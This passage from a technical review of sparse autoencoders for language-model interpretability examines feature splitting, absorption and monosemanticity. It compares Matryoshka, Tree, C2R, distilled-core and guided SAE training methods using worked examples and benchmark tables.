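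They then examined SAEs for two small models. For words with two meanings, between 18% and 36% of the active latents responded about equally to both, and a dictionary four times as wide had nearly the same share. These equal responses don't establish Ait Hou and Hwa's interpretation that the latents represent words instead of meanings, because a latent for singular nouns would also respond equally to both meanings of "bank". The latent they give as an example is unlikely to represent one particular word, because it responded similarly to both meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs.

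A latent that detects the word "bank" is monosemantic if the list of concepts includes the word itself, and polysemantic if the list includes only "financial institution" and "riverside". A test based on meanings may therefore count a clean word detector as a mixture, so the finding weakens some of the evidence against monosemanticity. It doesn't make the detector more useful for changing how the model handles finance without affecting how it handles rivers.

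Their proposed correction has a modest effect. It reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, though they consider this a lower bound. The confound also does not excuse poor concept identifiability. If a dictionary has separate latents for "bank" and "lender" but none for their shared meaning, someone looking for mentions of financial institutions still has to find both latents.

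## Training methods that try to satisfy both criteria

The ordinary training loss favours splitting and absorption, so researchers have tried changing the loss, the structure of the dictionary, or how they choose among finished dictionaries. Most of these methods target concept identifiability, and their effect on monosemanticity is less well tested.

### Choosing a width by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, left training alone and proposed a rule for choosing between trained SAEs. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each input, the sender must specify which latents are active and how strongly. With $M$ latents and $B$ bits for each strength, this takes at most about

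$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

bits. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but naming each one takes more bits. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the layer's 768 numbers directly. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper puts the cost of that code at 13,993 bits. Its formula actually gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405.

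One way to choose an SAE is to train many with different combinations of width and L0, keep those that reach a set reconstruction error, and pick the one with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE picked this way had latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments.

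Minimizing description length also discourages some splitting. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of inputs, and count only whether each latent is on or off. If the concepts are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits per input. Replacing them with three latents, one for each concept alone and one for both together, lowers L0 but takes 0.95 bits. If the concepts occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents take 0.69 bits, so minimizing description length favors splitting.

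Absorption remains a problem. In the earlier example, where 20% of inputs show dogs and 5% show poodles, the faithful pair of latents takes 1.01 bits and the absorbing pair takes 0.90. The faithful pair takes fewer bits only with a hierarchical code, which reports whether there is a dog and, only if there is, whether it is a poodle. That code takes 0.88 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a code is always shorter than the absorbing one, and suggest building SAEs with that structure. Their selection rule also requires training a set of SAEs to pick one.

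### Matryoshka SAEs

Any single width tends to lose either general latents or specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several widths at once. The latents have a fixed order, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes ending with the full width. For each size $m$ in the list, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the input without the rest:

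$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i w_i \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The activations $z_i$ are the same in every term, so if a general latent is off on poodles, it is also missing from the smaller reconstructions, which have no poodle latent to compensate for it.

The dog example shows the effect. Suppose the sizes are 1 and 2, and latent 1 is the dog latent.

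| | Faithful pair | Absorbing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error with latent 1 alone | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Squared error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Absorption now lowers L0 by 0.05 but raises the total error by 0.05. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the absorbing pair has the lower loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE it has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$.

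This protection works only when one of the sizes is large enough to include the general latent but too small to include the specific one. The main experiments used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so the protection does not apply between two latents within the first 2,048. Consistent with this, using three sizes gave more absorption than using five, and using ten gave slightly less, although ten also gave worse reconstruction and automated interpretation scores.

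The nested loss also encourages hedging, because each small dictionary has too few latents to represent all the concepts. Suppose latent 1 fires equally on every dog and has the direction $v_1 + a v_2$, where $v_2$ is the poodle direction. In the full dictionary, latent 2 can correct the resulting error on poodles, but not on other dogs. The total error across both dictionaries is $0.3a^2 + 0.05(1-a)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1/7$, so the dog latent includes a little of the poodle direction, though less than the $a = 1/4$ it would have as the only latent. A gain in concept identifiability can therefore reduce monosemanticity somewhat.

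In a toy experiment with a tree of concepts, the general latents of a Matryoshka SAE stayed on when more specific concepts were present, while those of a standard SAE switched off. The Matryoshka latents still overlapped slightly with other concepts, which is consistent with mild hedging. For a language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had one for "Lily".

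### How Matryoshka SAEs score

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with several other designs, using the same training data. These are the results for 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training a Matryoshka SAE with five dictionary sizes took about 50% longer than training a BatchTopK SAE. The two designs had similar automated interpretation scores, but Matryoshka latents seemed to share fewer components. Second SAEs trained on the decoder directions, following Leask and colleagues, explained 42% of the variance for the largest Matryoshka dictionary and 55% for the largest BatchTopK one.

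*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight scores: absorption, sparse probing, causal editing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). They reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and often no longer scored best at higher L0. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption became only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs but clearly worse in every other design.

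These five wins are not equally strong evidence. Chanin's tests give reasons to distrust SCR and TPP, and the advantage on SCR did not appear in the smaller model Pythia-160M. Sparse probing scores covered a narrow range, and the best results with a single latent came from plain ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. The gap in absorption is too large to dismiss as noise, but the test covers only first-letter concepts. The design did less well on other tests. On chess and Othello, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage at low L0 and some disadvantage at high L0, and the design ranked first in one study with planted concepts and last in the other.

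### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

The nested loss makes absorption costly, but the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues makes full absorption impossible between a latent and its assigned parent. If $p$ is the parent of latent $i$, the final activation is

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a poodle latent sits under a dog latent in the tree, it can fire only when the dog latent does. Dorrell proved that this pattern never occurs at an optimum of the ordinary objective, so training would remove it if the tree did not enforce it. If the poodle latent sits elsewhere in the tree, the dog latent can still fail to fire on poodles.

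With the gate alone, a parent could activate weakly on every input and do nothing but let its children activate. Tree SAEs therefore arrange latents in several layers, with parents in earlier layers than their children, and the loss sums the reconstruction error after each layer. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the general latents must therefore help reconstruct the input without the specific ones.

A rigid tree can leave latents stuck under parents that seldom fire, so the method periodically moves inactive children to parents with more error left to correct during training. It sums the loss on the inputs that activate each parent, then assigns children to maximize the smallest loss per child. If two parents have losses of 60 and 30 and there are three children to place, the first gets two and the second gets one. Even so, Tree SAEs have many more dead latents than other designs, and Cao and colleagues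 suggest a softer gate as a remedy.

The Tree SAE experiments used only GPT-2 Small. With about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption and automated interpretation, and reconstructed activations better. With about 6,000 latents, they had less splitting and absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but this advantage disappeared at 49,000. Child latents of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases of the parent concept. The tree also explicitly records which latents belong together, although some of the pairs are unrelated in meaning.

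### Penalising redundant pairs

An ordinary sparsity penalty looks at one input at a time, so it can't distinguish one dog latent from two that divide the dogs between them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty based on each latent's activity across a whole batch of inputs:

$$a_i = \sqrt{\sum_n z_i(x_n)^2}$$

In a batch with 100 dogs, a single latent that fires at strength 1 on all of them has $a = 10$. Two latents that fire on 80 and 20 of the dogs have values of 8.9 and 4.5, which add up to 13.4. Total activity is 100 in both cases, so an L1 penalty would treat the two arrangements alike. The full penalty is

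$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^2\,\left(a_i + a_{j(i)}\right)$$

where $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. The factor $\rho_i^2$ is there so that the penalty mostly leaves unrelated latents alone.

In the dog example, the cosine matters more than the batch activity, which Jin and colleagues present as the main reason the method works. In a batch with 50 poodles and 150 other dogs, the two batch activities sum to 21.2 for the faithful pair and 22.2 for the absorbing pair, but only 20.6 if the poodle latent absorbs 37% of the dog direction on poodles. Without the cosine factor, the penalty would therefore favour partial absorption over none. The cosine factor makes the faithful pair's penalty zero, because the pair's directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues acknowledge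 that their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition, which held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs tested, and most of the exceptions had little absorption.

This table gives averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 100. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions without using batch activity.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Automated interpretation | Output preserved (1 is perfect) |
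|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.096 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.067 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.058 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with the C2R penalty | 0.066 | 1.038 | 0.931 | 0.963 |

The penalty cut absorption by about two thirds, but OrtSAE already achieved most of that reduction, and the 95% intervals for the two methods overlap. The evidence on splitting is weaker. Across 26 letters, averages of 1.096 and 1.038 latents per letter correspond to 2.5 surplus latents and one surplus latent, and those intervals overlap too. On Qwen3-8B, all four designs had the same amount of splitting.

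The paper's text credits C2R with the lowest absorption in these runs and on Llama-3-8B, but its tables give lower values for Matryoshka SAEs in both cases. C2R preserves the model's output slightly better than Matryoshka SAEs do. It can also improve other designs, and adding it to a TopK SAE reduced absorption from 0.268 to 0.075. The penalty weight has to be set carefully, since doubling the chosen value reduced absorption further but harmed reconstruction. Some distinct concepts may have similar directions in the model, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could suppress them.

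### Keeping a core of latents

The nested loss and the C2R penalty can produce a different dictionary on every training run. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a small set of latents that persists through retraining. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they estimate how much each latent in its smallest nested dictionary affects the language model's prediction loss. The estimate multiplies the latent's activation by the slope of the loss along its decoder direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, freeze their encoder rows, reset everything else and train again.

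After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, the core consisted of the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles, about 0.3% of the dictionary's 65,536 latents. This core remained in use when a new SAE was trained with it, whereas a random core of the same size became almost inactive. The selected directions are therefore useful for reconstruction.

Their stability is less certain. Many latents carried over between cycles only when the limit on active latents outside the core was 160 or 320. Few did at limits of 20 to 80, and training failed at 640. All seven cycles also come from one sequence, with frozen encoder rows carried from each cycle to the next, so running the whole procedure from several independent starts would be a stronger test. A latent's behaviour can also change even when its encoder row is frozen, because retraining the SAE can change the latent's firing threshold and decoder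 direction.

SAEs built around the core improved on Matryoshka SAEs in several tests, particularly absorption and causal editing, but their automated interpretation scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main version, the core latents are exempt from the sparsity limit, so these SAEs can have more active latents than their nominal limit. A version without the exemption showed similar trends. Finding the core takes seven training runs, though later SAEs that reuse it take no more compute to train than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

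Martin-Linares and Ling describe the core latents as already monosemantic because sparse training produced them, but sparse training also produces mixed latents. Selecting latents for their influence may even favour mixed ones, since Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant latents tend to be less monosemantic.

### Assigning concepts in advance

When researchers already know which concepts they need, they can use labels during training. For example, they might reserve one latent for toxic language and add a loss term that grows when the latent's activation disagrees with the label. Härle and colleagues train their guided SAEs this way. For toxicity, writing style and private information, they report better monosemanticity and more precise steering with less damage to text quality. Since their monosemanticity score mostly reflects concept identifiability, most of the improvement is probably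 in identifiability.

*AlignSAE* (2025) likewise binds each concept to one latent. In a test with six concepts, turning up the correct latent sharply improved the model's predictions of held-out answers, while turning up a wrong concept's latent did not. This test gives more direct evidence about a latent's effects than a score based only on when the latent fires.

Supervision reduces an SAE's ability to find unlisted concepts. The labels also determine what the reserved latent learns. If most toxic examples in the training data mention politics, a latent can match the labels well and still mix toxicity with politics. *Concept-SAE* (2025) tries to preserve the ability to find new concepts by training a separate module on labels for whether each listed concept is present and where it appears in the input. The rest of the dictionary can learn other features, but the labels don't ensure that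 those latents will meet either criterion. A guided latent is most useful compared with an ordinary supervised probe when someone wants to change the model's behaviour as well as detect a concept.

### Grouping latents after training

In their 2025 circuit-tracing work, Anthropic researchers accept splitting and deal with it during analysis. They trace which latents contributed to a particular answer, then group related ones by hand into a single node. If the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, several Texas-related latents can become one "Texas" node. The latents come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input.

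Grouping latents works well when a dictionary has divided a concept cleanly, such as dogs into poodles and other dogs. It can fix poor concept identifiability but not polysemanticity, because it cannot separate a latent that mixes dogs with bread. Absorption is harder to fix, because the person grouping the latents has to notice that a latent labelled "short" also represents "starts with S". A group assembled for one answer may also miss latents that represent the same concept in other texts. Klotz and colleagues' coalitions address this problem, but they need labels.

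### Gains on one criterion or both

The methods differ in which criterion they improve and in how strong the evidence is:

| Method | Concept identifiability | Monosemanticity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Discourages some combined latents, but not absorption | Little direct evidence | Training many SAEs |
| Matryoshka | Large gain on first letters | Similar interpretation scores, with a risk of hedging | Longer training, slightly worse reconstruction |
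| Tree SAE | About equal to Matryoshka | Similar interpretation scores | Many dead latents |
| C2R | Clear gain on absorption, uncertain gain on splitting | Similar interpretation scores | May suppress concepts with similar directions |
| Distilled core | Less absorption than Matryoshka | Lower interpretation scores at low L0 | Repeated training |
| Guided training | Gain on labelled concepts | Better steering, within the labelled set | Labels and less discovery |
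| Grouping by hand | Repairs splits in one analysis | No change | Manual work and judgement |

Guided training has the best case for improving both criteria, but only for the concepts on its list. Among the unsupervised methods, Matryoshka SAEs have the broadest evidence, but their similar interpretation scores do not rule out hedging in the decoder. Matryoshka SAEs and distilled cores both did well on causal editing. This suggests some improvement in the effects of groups of latents on the model, but not that any single latent has only one effect.
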